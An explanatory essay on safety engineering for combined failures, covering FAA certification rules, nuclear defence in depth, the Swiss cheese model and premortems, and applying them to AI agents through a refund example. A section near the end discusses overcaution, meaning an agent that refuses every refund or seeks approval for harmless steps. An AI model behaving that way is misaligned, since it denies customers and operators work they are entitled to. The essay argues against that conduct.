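# Designing for several failures at once, in safety-critical engineering and AI agents

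## What it means to design for several failures

In safety engineering, designing for several failures means assuming that any part of an aircraft, a reactor or a piece of software can fail, and working out what happens when two or more parts fail during the same flight, shift or run. Aviation and nuclear power developed most of the methods, because a single failure seldom harms a well-protected system. The methods also apply to AI agents, in which an AI model carries out a task by operating other software, often with a person supervising. An agent depends on data, tools and people, and all of them can go wrong in the same run.

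### One refund, with and without faults

For example, an online shop might let an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The surrounding software gives the model the message, the shop's refund policy, a copy of the order record and its standing instructions. Together these form the model's context, which is all the text and data it has when it chooses its next step. The model then produces a tool call, a request that makes other software read or change something. In this case, the request is for the payment service to send the customer £40. Because money is leaving the shop, an employee reads a summary on a screen and approves the request. This employee is the operator, meaning a person who runs, supervises or approves the work of a machine or agent. The payment service checks that nobody has already refunded the order, sends the money and returns a confirmation.

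The agent pipeline consists of the model, its instructions, its context, its tools, the surrounding software and the operator. The nominal case is a run in which every part works as intended.

In a variation on this example, the customer phoned yesterday and a colleague refunded the kettle, but the money has not arrived yet, so today the customer writes in as well. The agent's copy of the order record is a day old and does not show the refund. Three weeks ago, a software update switched off the payment service's check for duplicates, and nobody noticed.

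Neither fault does any harm alone. If only the record is out of date, the agent requests a second refund and the duplicate check rejects it. If only the check is switched off, the record shows yesterday's refund and the agent requests nothing. If both faults occur together, the shop pays the refund twice. The operator can't catch the error from the summary on the screen, because it comes from the same day-old record.

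The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns aircraft makers that failures with minor effects individually may have catastrophic effects together. The warning appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to show that the systems of a large aeroplane are safe.

Developers have met faults much like those in the refund. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,602 problem reports and fixes from 40 agent projects on GitHub and examined 385 faults by hand. It placed 86 in the agent's reasoning and control, 67 in context and memory, 62 in tools and outside services, and 155 in the underlying infrastructure, which includes software dependencies and failure handling. These four counts total 370, not 385. In one project, Langflow, a wrong configuration caused the whole pipeline to run several times and duplicated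 its tool calls. Two other projects also had faults: CAMEL mishandled the timestamps in its stored history, and MindsDB suppressed errors from a database deletion.

These counts probably understate faults that produce plausible output and no complaint, because the sample includes only problems that somebody noticed, reported and closed. Shah and colleagues also filtered out user mistakes as noise, so the sample is no guide to the human part of the pipeline.

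### Faults, failures and safeguards

A fault is a defect or wrong state in one part, such as the day-old order record or the disabled check. A failure is the event in which a part stops doing what it is meant to do. The payment service's duplicate check, for example, failed at the update. The FAA counts malfunction as well as loss of function as failure, so a tool that returns the wrong balance has failed just as much as one that returns nothing, although the wrong balance is far harder to spot. A silent fault is a wrong output that looks valid and raises no error, as the day-old order record did.

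Computer scientists put a third term, "error", between fault and failure. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes a repeating chain in which a fault becomes active and produces an error, the error spreads until it produces a failure, and the failure causes a fault somewhere else. He builds on the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. In the refund example, the copying job that did not run is the fault, the missing entry in the context is the error, and the unwarranted tool call is the failure, which reaches the payment service as a bad input. In aviation, the FAA uses "error" differently, to mean a mistake by crew, maintenance staff or developers, which can cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

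A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, so it can remain in the system until a second failure occurs. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, says in its safety glossary that a component has failed as soon as it becomes incapable of working, whether or not anyone needs it at that time. A failed backup may therefore go unnoticed until someone tests it or the main system fails. The shop's duplicate check failed in this way, and every refund looked normal during the three weeks it wasn't working.

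A safeguard is anything or anyone meant to prevent, catch, limit or undo a failure. Engineers arrange safeguards in several ways, and three of their terms for these arrangements are easy to confuse.

- Redundancy means having more than one means of doing the same job. The shop could look up past refunds in its own database and also at the payment provider. The FAA writes independence into its definition, so two lookups that read the same copied file would not qualify. Independence here means that the failure of one part does not make the failure of another more likely.
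- A fail-safe part is one whose failure leads to a harmless or tolerable state. If the payment service cannot reach the refund history, it holds the money and puts the request in a queue. Some honest customers then wait a day, which is the price of the arrangement.
- Defence in depth means several safeguards in succession, each meant to hold if the one before it fails.

Defence in depth comes from nuclear power. The IAEA describes it as consecutive and independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before anyone was harmed, and it lists five. The first prevents abnormal operation, the second detects and controls deviations, the third stops an accident from damaging the reactor core, the fourth limits an accident if the third fails, and the fifth reduces the effects of a release of radioactive material. A shop could build a modest equivalent from up-to-date records, an alarm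 for outdated ones, a check for duplicates, a daily cap on refunds, and a nightly comparison of the accounts that lets staff recover money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, *Defense in depth*, instead stresses that the plant must not rely exclusively on any one layer, however robust.

### Four ways in which failures combine

The FAA asks aircraft makers to consider several independent failures, several failures with a common cause, undetected failures, and cascading effects. A remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another.

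In an **independent coincidence**, two unrelated parts happen to fail in the same run. Suppose one order record in 100 is out of date and the duplicate check is down for one request in 1,000. If neither failure makes the other more or less likely, the two probabilities multiply, and both failures occur in about one request in 100,000. Reducing either failure rate reduces the combined rate in proportion.

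In a **shared cause** failure, one event or defect defeats two or more parts. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Suppose an operator who sees a correct record misses one unwarranted refund in 20. A designer who multiplied the model's failure rate of 1/100 by the operator's 1/20 would expect a bad request to get past both once in 2,000 requests. But the operator's screen shows the same outdated record the model used, so the true figure is close to one in 100. The probability that A and B both fail is P(A) × P(B given A), and the designer wrongly used P(B) instead of P(B given A). Showing the operator the payment provider's own records would lower the figure, but a more attentive operator would hardly change it.

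One failure can trigger the next. For example, a payment service fails to answer within ten seconds. The surrounding software treats this as a failed payment and repeats the request, although the first payment went through. Repeated requests from many runs then slow the service further, and more of them time out. The second failure follows from the software's ordinary response to the first, and a design that stops the spread does more good than a more reliable payment service.

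When **a latent failure meets a later one**, how long the first lies undiscovered can matter more than how often it happens. Suppose a duplicate check breaks after 1,000 days of service on average. If staff find and repair the break within a day, the check is out of action about 0.1 per cent of the time. If they take 100 days to find it, the same check is out of action about 9 per cent of the time. The FAA calls the relevant period exposure time and measures it from when people last knew the item worked to when they will next know it works.

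A single incident can involve more than one of these. The double refund combined a latent failure in the duplicate check with a shared cause behind the model's and the operator's errors.

### The fail-safe design concept in aviation

The FAA uses "fail-safe" to describe a whole approach to design, not just a property of a single part. The designer must assume that any single element, component or connection in any system fails during any one flight, however improbable the failure is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. Catastrophic means several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The designer should also consider further failures during the same flight, detected or latent, and combinations of them.

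Because of the phrase "regardless of how probable", a designer cannot defend a fatal weak point by arguing that the part hardly ever breaks. That argument would often rest on poor evidence anyway, since data on component failure rates are, as the FAA concedes, not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable and experienced person would say simply will not occur, and the FAA does not allow probability calculations in making that judgement.

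The rule is stricter than it first appears, because the FAA counts a set of failures as one unless the designer can show that they are independent of each other. If we apply the rule to the refund, with a run in place of a flight, the model's reading of the record and the operator's approval would count as one element, because one stale file would make both fail. A double refund is nowhere near catastrophic in the FAA's sense, and a shop might reasonably accept it. The comparison is closer for an agent that can delete a company's only copy of its customer data.

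The FAA lists eleven techniques for meeting the concept. They fall into four groups by purpose. The last column of the table gives possible counterparts in the refund pipeline.

| Purpose | Techniques in the FAA's list | Possible counterpart for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Make failures rare and leave room for mistakes | Designed integrity and quality, including limits on service life; proven reliability; safety margins; tolerance of foreseeable human errors | Well-tested tool code; a refund request that cannot exceed the price of the order |
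| Keep the function going and keep failures apart | Redundancy or backup systems; isolation of systems and components from each other | A second refund history at the payment provider, separate from the shop's database |
| Find failures and respond | Failure warnings; the ability to check a component's condition; crew procedures | An alarm on old records; a daily dummy duplicate that tests the check; written steps for the operator |
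| Limit the damage | Designed limits on the effects of a failure; a designed failure path | A daily cap on refunds; a queue that holds doubtful requests with the money unmoved |

One technique alone is "seldom adequate", according to the FAA, and a design usually needs two or more. For example, two hydraulic systems protect an aircraft against the loss of either, but if their pipes run side by side, one burst component can cut both, so redundancy needs isolation. It also needs a warning, because if the first system fails without one, the crew will believe they still have two systems when one more failure would leave them with none. The warning is of little use unless the crew have a procedure to follow. The FAA usually accepts the analysis of a redundant system as complete only once it shows that the channels are isolated from each other and that each is reliable enough.

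Warnings can fail too. When a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the FAA considers the failure together with the loss of its warning, and also treats the loss of the warning as a failure condition in its own right. It gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can defeat the monitor that should have caught the fault. An AI agent would have a similar problem if its alarm for old records relied on each record's own timestamp and the software had set that timestamp incorrectly.

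### From the single-fault test to probabilities

In the early years of aviation, by the FAA's account, engineers judged aircraft systems against a "single fault" criterion or the fail-safe concept. A single-fault test suits a simple machine, but it passes any design in which disaster needs two failures, however likely the two may be. As designers gave aircraft more functions whose loss could be fatal, the systems became more complex and interacted more. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of parts. For example, 20 parts form 190 pairs, and 200 parts form 19,900. Nobody can protect an aircraft equally against all of them, so engineers needed a way to identify the pairs that mattered.

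In the 1960s, the British regulators who certified the supersonic airliner Concorde used probability to limit hazards from the design of aircraft systems. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that these hazards caused a tenth of them, so they set a ceiling of one such accident per ten million hours. They later divided this ceiling among individual failure conditions. The FAA adopted the approach in its first circular on the subject, in September 1982, which attached numerical limits to words such as "improbable" that were already in its rules.

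The older test still applies alongside the numbers, so a single failure that leads to catastrophe is unacceptable however small its calculated probability. The FAA insists that figures supplement engineering judgement, and a favourable calculation is not enough if experience shows that a condition can occur. Putting the single-failure test and judgement ahead of calculation seems right for agents too, because the failure rates needed for a calculation are often guesses, while anyone can ask what happens if a particular record in a pipeline is wrong.

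### Reason's slices, and what the picture leaves out

The best-known image of combined failure comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared the defences of a hazardous system to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another in *Human error* (2000). The slices include engineered defences, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, as well as people and procedures. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

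Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions arise from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and may lie dormant for years. The term "latent condition" is broader than "latent failure" because the decision need not have been a mistake. A shop may have sound business reasons for assigning one operator to approve 600 refunds a day, but the decision still creates a hole.

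The picture has its roots in nuclear defence in depth. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts that the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and that Reason added the holes. The Australian air safety investigator Rob Lee later added the comparison to cheese.

The Swiss cheese model mainly leaves out dependence between the slices. Larouzee and Le Coze quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who objected that the model assumes the barriers are independent and that whether their holes line up is partly a matter of chance. In this model, the refund pipeline has three slices: the AI model, the operator and the duplicate check. The diagram doesn't show that a single stale file opens the holes in the first two together, or that a failure in one slice can cause a failure in the next. Other critics they review call the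 Swiss cheese model static and linear, or complain that it gives no guidance on what the holes are in a real system.

Reason's text is more complete than his drawing. He wrote that latent conditions both provoke mistakes at work and weaken the defences, which amounts to a shared cause. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, pointed out that earlier versions of the model had also shown causal pathways that the 2000 version dropped. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the picture as a shared aid to thinking and cite Reason's remark that he never meant it as a scientific model that experiments could refute.

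It is less certain that people do share it. Perneger asked 85 health-care quality professionals who claimed to know the picture well about what it meant. On average, 15.3 of their 23 answers matched his reading, compared with the 11.5 expected from guessing. Nearly nine in ten said that plugging a hole makes the system safer, but only about a third said the same of adding a slice. The respondents were volunteers, and Perneger himself decided which answers were right, so the exact scores mean little. The gap is still interesting because adding a safeguard is a common response to an accident, and the drawing doesn't show whether the new slice will have its holes in the same places as the old ones.

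## How assuming failure differs from pessimism

Pessimism is a forecast that things will probably go wrong. In defensive design, the designer considers each part and asks what would happen if it failed. The answer is the same whether the failure is common or rare, so a designer can ask this even about a part that almost never fails, as the FAA requires aircraft makers to do.

The expected loss from a failure is P(F) × L, where P(F) is the probability of the failure and L is the loss if it happens. Optimists and pessimists disagree about P(F). A designer who assumes the failure will happen is asking how large L would be and what could reduce it.

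People who disagree about how likely a failure is can still approve the same design. Suppose a backup of an online shop's customer database costs £200 a year, and losing the database without a backup would cost £500,000. An optimist puts the chance of losing it in any year at one in 1,000, which makes the expected loss £500 a year. A pessimist puts the chance at one in 20, which makes it £25,000. Both should buy the backup, because it is worth buying whenever the chance of loss is above one in 2,500 (£200 divided by £500,000). Their temperaments would lead to different decisions only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of that threshold. Pessimism also doesn't guarantee a careful design, since a manager who is sure the business will fail may see no point in backups.

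### What happens when people imagine failure

The psychologist Gary Klein turned the conditional question into a meeting called a premortem, described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, and they read the reasons out in turn. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Team members explain a failure they assume has happened, instead of listing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for planners of military air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until the premortem pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field.

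Klein cited one experiment in support, published by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. It tested prospective hindsight, imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why. *The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence, reports that people who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

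The 30 per cent figure has changed meaning as people have repeated it. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30 per cent. A medical paper, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, describes a 30 per cent gain in accuracy at identifying future outcomes. The Alliance for Decision Education tells readers they have a 30 per cent chance of identifying future outcomes correctly. The original result was equivalent to listing 13 reasons instead of ten.

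A later experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) did examine quality. As Collins recounts, it divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Experts scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and they were better at spotting the risks that planners had missed in the real case behind the exercise. This is the best evidence for the method, although it comes from at most 25 teams.

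Most of the other experiments measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza. According to Collins, a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for responding to a computer security breach. Confidence fell more among those who imagined that the plan had failed than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and neither experiment checked confidence against how a plan turned out. The effect may also be unreliable. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce an earlier finding that students become less overconfident about an exam after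 listing reasons why they might do badly.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely than it is. Schneier (2008), in *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)*, describes an experiment before the 1976 US presidential election in which people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would, and the same happened with Gerald Ford. In a premortem, people only suppose that a design has failed, but this could likewise lead them to expect failure. One remedy is to imagine errors in both directions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt in which a language model making forecasts must explain one future where the consensus forecast was too high and another where it was too low. A design team could also write down its estimates of failure rates before the premortem and revise them only when someone produces evidence.

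It is less clear that people act on the failures they imagine. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining a bad result reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining a good one. But participants also blamed the imagined failure more often on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they did no more than the others to improve their results. Listing "bad luck" as a cause of failure doesn't help a designer until someone asks what the system will do when it happens.

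### Defensive pessimism

Some people habitually prepare for a task by setting low expectations and then thinking through, in concrete detail, what might go wrong. Psychologists call this strategy defensive pessimism. *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation* (Norem, 2008) gives the example of Sarah, an anxious traveller. She pictures heavy traffic, a lost suitcase and a cancelled hotel booking, so she leaves early, carries a spare copy of her presentation and rings the hotel to confirm.

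Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor reported two experiments on the strategy in *Defensive pessimism* (1986). The first indicated that low expectations can help people keep their anxiety from becoming debilitating. In the second, defensive pessimists performed worse when the experimenters interfered with the strategy, but not when they could use it undisturbed. Ten years later, Spencer and Norem asked people to throw darts after imagining a poor performance, a flawless one or a relaxing scene. Defensive pessimists scored highest after imagining the poor performance. Norem adds that people who prefer not to dwell on a task beforehand do worse when they have to.

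Seery, West and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of negative reflection for defensive pessimists*, investigated how the strategy works. They gave 58 students a timed test of finding a word that links three others, such as "ball" for "base, snow, dance". Beforehand, each student wrote about the test going terribly, about it going perfectly or about something relaxing. Among the defensive pessimists, 17 per cent of those who had imagined disaster guessed at least once, compared with 80 per cent of those who had imagined relaxing. The first group also had a stronger threat response, measured from their heart and circulation. Imagining disaster made these students tenser and more careful, but the number of correct answers did not differ significantly. Only 27 of the 58 students were defensive pessimists, split across three conditions, so each percentage is based on a handful of people.

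The questionnaire used to select these students included the statement that they expected the worst even though they knew they would probably do all right, and Seery and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a poor academic record. The students used low expectations to prepare, but those expectations were a bad guide to their results. According to Norem, defensive pessimists usually perform as well as optimists but report more stress. A design team can list possible failures by following a procedure and base its expectations on data, without having to adopt a pessimistic mood.

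### Preoccupation with failure

High-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations, do dangerous work with few serious accidents. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call one habit of these organisations "preoccupation with failure". Staff treat a small lapse as a possible symptom of a wider problem, and managers encourage them to report their own mistakes. People there also distrust long runs of success, because success tempts them to trim safety margins.

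Assuming failure mostly concerns things that have already happened, even though the phrase sounds gloomy. Suppose the shop's nightly comparison of accounts turns up one double refund, and staff recover the £40. A contented team would close the case. A team that assumes failure would ask why the payment service let the second refund through, and would discover that the duplicate check had been off for three weeks. It doesn't need to believe that another double refund is likely to ask that question.

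*Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, focused on high-reliability organisations because in theory they should be good at learning from failure. The evidence that the habit of assuming failure itself prevents accidents is weaker, because researchers described the habit by studying organisations with good records. Those studies cannot show how many other organisations had the same habit and still had accidents.

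### The case against worst-case thinking

Assuming a failure in order to analyse it is different from acting as though it were certain. According to Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012), Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, reportedly said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping Al Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". Treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by 100.

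The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized this way of reasoning in a 2010 essay, *Worst-Case Thinking*. He objected that people who reason this way consider only what could go wrong, ignore what an action might achieve, and expect whoever proposes it to prove that the worst case is impossible. The reasoning can also support opposite conclusions. When volcanic ash from Iceland drifted into flight paths, people could argue either that flying would kill passengers or that grounding the planes would kill patients waiting for organs. His last objection was that worst-case thinking replaces knowledge with imagination. The exercise therefore has no stopping point, because someone can always imagine another failure.

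The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, called this "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden. Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance. But he rejects precaution against everything at once, and Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, recommends balancing costs against benefits instead.

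The same criticism applies less to the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures. The ban disregards probability, but it covers only failures that would kill several people, and an aircraft maker can satisfy it by changing the design, without grounding the aircraft. For combinations of failures, the FAA does consider probability. Such a fixed rule is easiest to defend where the harm is extreme and the failure rates are uncertain. Elsewhere, good designers weigh how bad and how likely a failure would be against the safeguard's drawbacks, including any harm it does.

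### When a confirmation step pays for itself

Suppose an agent tidies the shop's customer accounts. It deletes some permanently and moves others to an archive, from which staff can restore them. It picks the wrong account one time in 200. An employee could confirm each action first, which would take two minutes and cost £1 in wages per action. This would catch 80 per cent of the mistakes. A wrong deletion costs the shop £2,000 in lost data and compensation, while a wrongly archived account costs £5 to put right.

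| Per action | Permanent deletion | Archiving |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without confirmation | £10.00 | £0.025 |
| Expected loss that confirmation prevents | £8.00 | £0.02 |
| Cost of confirmation | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Net effect of confirmation | £7.00 gained | £0.98 lost |

Confirmation is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the share of mistakes that the employee catches, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of asking. With these figures, confirmation is worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake exceeds £250.

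The shop doesn't need a precise error rate to decide which actions need confirmation. Confirming deletions is worthwhile if the agent is wrong more than once in 1,600 actions, and confirming archiving is worthwhile only if it is wrong more than once in four. An optimist and a pessimist whose estimates both fall between those rates would both choose to confirm deletions but not archiving. This partly answers the complaint that nobody knows the true probabilities.

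Useless confirmations can also make the others less effective, because people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading. If the employee's catch rate fell from 80 per cent to 5 per cent, confirming a deletion would prevent only 50p of expected loss and would no longer cover its cost.

A different safeguard might do better than either choice. Suppose the shop keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, at a cost of 10p each, and staff notice 90 per cent of wrong deletions in that time and restore the accounts for £5 each. The expected loss per deletion falls from £10 to about £1.02. Also requiring confirmation would cost £1 and prevent another 82p of loss, so it isn't worth adding. Expected loss is a poor guide only when a single loss could ruin the business. If the agent could delete the entire customer database, for example, the owner might sensibly pay for more protection than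 the expected loss would justify.

### Agents that refuse or ask too often

An agent that refuses whenever it might be mistaken can do more harm than it prevents. In the refund example, about one order record in 100 is out of date. If the agent therefore refused all of 1,000 refund requests, it would prevent at most ten wrongful payments of £40, or £400 in total. It would also turn away up to 990 customers with broken kettles and good claims. If each of those refusals took only £1 of staff time to sort out, the shop would lose more than it saved. Asking the operator before every harmless lookup also wastes time.

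Anthropic takes a similar view in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how it wants its AI model Claude to behave. It rejects "refuse-if-in-doubt" help, says that being unhelpful is never trivially safe, and regards the risks of too much caution as just as real as the risks of harm. It generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but favours clear rules where mistakes would be so severe that predictability becomes critical. For the account-tidying agent, that would suggest a fixed rule for permanent deletions and judgement for archiving. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the document intends.

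The constitution also says that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude have their own. The same reasoning applies to ordinary faults. An agent that assumed every other safeguard had failed would have grounds to refuse almost anything. The designer's job is to ask what happens if each safeguard, including the agent, fails, so that the agent does not have to assume the worst in every run.

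This arrangement depends on the other safeguards working. The refund agent could reasonably have left duplicates to the payment service, but the service's check was off and nothing in the agent's context showed this. Adding safeguards can even make a system less safe if each one becomes laxer because the others exist. In the account-tidying agent's case, if another check already caught 80 per cent of wrong deletions, also asking an employee would cost £1 and still prevent £1.60 of expected loss, provided that the employee's misses were independent of the check's. If the employee caught only the mistakes that the check had already caught, spending the £1 would prevent no further loss.

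## Choosing which combinations the design must survive

A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failed parts and 161,700 possible triples. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each combination, the pairs would take more than five months of full-time work and the triples about 15 years. These counts are for parts that can fail in only one way. If every part can either stop working or produce a wrong result, there are 19,800 pairs of failures and almost 1.3 million triples.

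Every field therefore needs a rule for limiting the combinations it considers. Aviation regulators limit how often each kind of outcome may happen, and add special rules for single failures and for pairs that include a hidden failure. Nuclear regulators name the accidents a plant must survive and the extra failures it must survive with them. Grid planners assume the loss of one line or generator, give the operators time to respond, and then assume the loss of another.

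### Severity classes in aviation

An aircraft maker starts from the bad outcomes and works back to the parts. Its engineers list the failure conditions, meaning the states that failures could put the aircraft in, such as a loss of all hydraulic power. They grade each condition by its effects, for which the FAA uses five classes, and the grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur. Combinations that cause at most inconvenience then need little study.

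| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | What the limit means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | May happen at least once in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins; physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Unlikely in the life of any one aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them |
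| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | May happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | Should never happen in the life of all aircraft of the type |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the British limit for Concorde of one such accident per ten million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit.

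Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. One condition at the limit would cause 0.09 accidents on average, so the airlines would probably never see one. A hundred such conditions would cause nine. The maker therefore learns little about the safety of the whole aircraft from showing that one condition meets the limit, unless it also knows how many others come close to it. The FAA says its figures are not targets for accident rates. It keeps them because aircraft designed with these figures, fail-safe techniques and engineering judgement have had an acceptable safety record. That record supports using all three together, but it can't show that one in a billion is the right number.

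### Why dependent failures count as one

The ban on catastrophic single failures applies alongside these limits. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule on how makers of large aeroplanes must assess their systems, states the ban explicitly. The agency had accidentally removed it from the general rule in 1970, although manufacturers kept following it.

Bombardier, Airbus and Canada's aviation regulator wanted a related rule about aircraft structures to let manufacturers leave out a single failure if they showed that it was extremely improbable. Boeing supported including single failures regardless of probability, and the FAA refused the exception.

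The disagreement is about whether anyone can show such a thing. The 1,000 aircraft in the example would need 333 years to fly a billion hours, so experience could never confirm that a single part fails only once in a billion hours. Two independent parts could together reach the same rate on a one-hour flight if each failed about once in 32,000 hours. The 1,000 aircraft together fly that many hours in four days, so their maker would soon have good data on each part.

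The calculation for two parts works only if their failures are independent. Unless the maker can show that they are, the FAA counts both failures as one. Suppose each of two control channels has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail on one flight in ten billion. But if one failure in 100 comes from something that disables both channels, such as a shared power supply, they will fail together on about one flight in ten million, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophe.

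Bombardier called the definition ambiguous because most single failures affect only one component. The FAA kept it so that manufacturers would count several components failing from a common cause as a single failure.

Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability. For example, manufacturers have generally been unable to show that a jam in the flight controls is extremely improbable. The 2024 rule therefore requires them to assume that a jam happens and show that the aircraft can still land. The combined probability of any further failures that would prevent a safe landing must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The rule exempts jams just before touchdown, when the pilots have no time to recover, but manufacturers must reduce the risk of those jams as far as practical.

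### Two failures, one of them latent

The one-in-a-billion limit is an average over all flights by aircraft of one type, so a design can meet it even if a small number of flights are very dangerous. Suppose a backup has failed without anyone noticing on one flight in a million, and the main system fails once in 1,000 hours. The average chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour, which is within the limit. But on a flight with the broken backup, the chance is 1 in 1,000 per hour.

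The FAA added a rule in 2024 for catastrophes that result from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. The maker must meet three conditions:

- It is impractical to add more fault tolerance, such as a monitor that would reveal the latent failure or a further backup.
- Once any one latent failure is present, the chance that later failures complete the catastrophe is "remote", meaning about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
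- The probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with the same later failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

A design that meets the last two conditions must still meet the overall limit. For example, a latent failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000, combined with a later failure at 1 in 100,000 per hour, gives 1 in 100 million per hour, which is ten times the limit for a catastrophe. The table shows how the three numerical limits work together.

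| Chance that the latent failure is present | Chance per hour of the later failure | Chance per hour of both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | Fails, because the latent failure is present too often |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | Fails, because flights with the latent failure are too dangerous |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | Fails, because the combination is too likely |
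| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in a billion | Meets all three limits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | Meets all three limits |

A design that meets the numerical limits can still break the rule if the maker could practically have added another layer of protection. The FAA's example is Lauda Air Flight 004, which crashed after two failures in an engine's thrust reverser system. Regulators then required a third lock on the reverser, so a similar crash would take three failures.

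### What the industry objected to

The FAA originally proposed to go further. If a maker could not eliminate a latent failure that might contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, it would have had to limit the probability of that failure between inspections to 1 in 1,000. If that was impractical, it would have had to minimize how long the failure could last.

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit did not depend on how many other failures the accident required. The same limit would have applied to a latent failure that was harmless without four others and to one that required only a single other failure. The regulators of Brazil and Canada also asked the FAA to drop the figure and match the European rule.

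The FAA moved the 1 in 1,000 limit for this wider group into its guidance, as one acceptable way to comply. Under the binding text, makers must now eliminate these latent failures as far as practical and otherwise minimise how long they last. Systems are exempt if they would meet the hazardous and catastrophic limits even with the latent failure certain to be present. The 1 in 1,000 limit remains binding where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe.

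It seems sensible to apply the limit only in these cases, where an aircraft with the latent failure is one failure away from disaster. Applying it everywhere could also have done harm. In its guidance, the FAA warns that frequent checks can mean complicated maintenance between flights, which makes mistakes more likely. In such cases, it prefers less frequent work in a proper maintenance facility.

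Another change made the rule stricter than Boeing had suggested. Boeing wanted to apply the 1 in 1,000 limit to each latent failure, but the final text applies it to the summed probability of all the latent failures that could combine with the same later one. For example, three such latent failures with a probability of 1 in 2,000 each would pass individually, but their sum is 1.5 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit.

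Garmin also questioned the cost of applying the new limits to systems that had never had to meet them. The FAA replied that manufacturers already had to meet an equivalent European rule, so the American one would add little or no cost. This answers the objection about extra cost, but it doesn't show that the European rule was worth its cost.

### The single failure criterion in nuclear power

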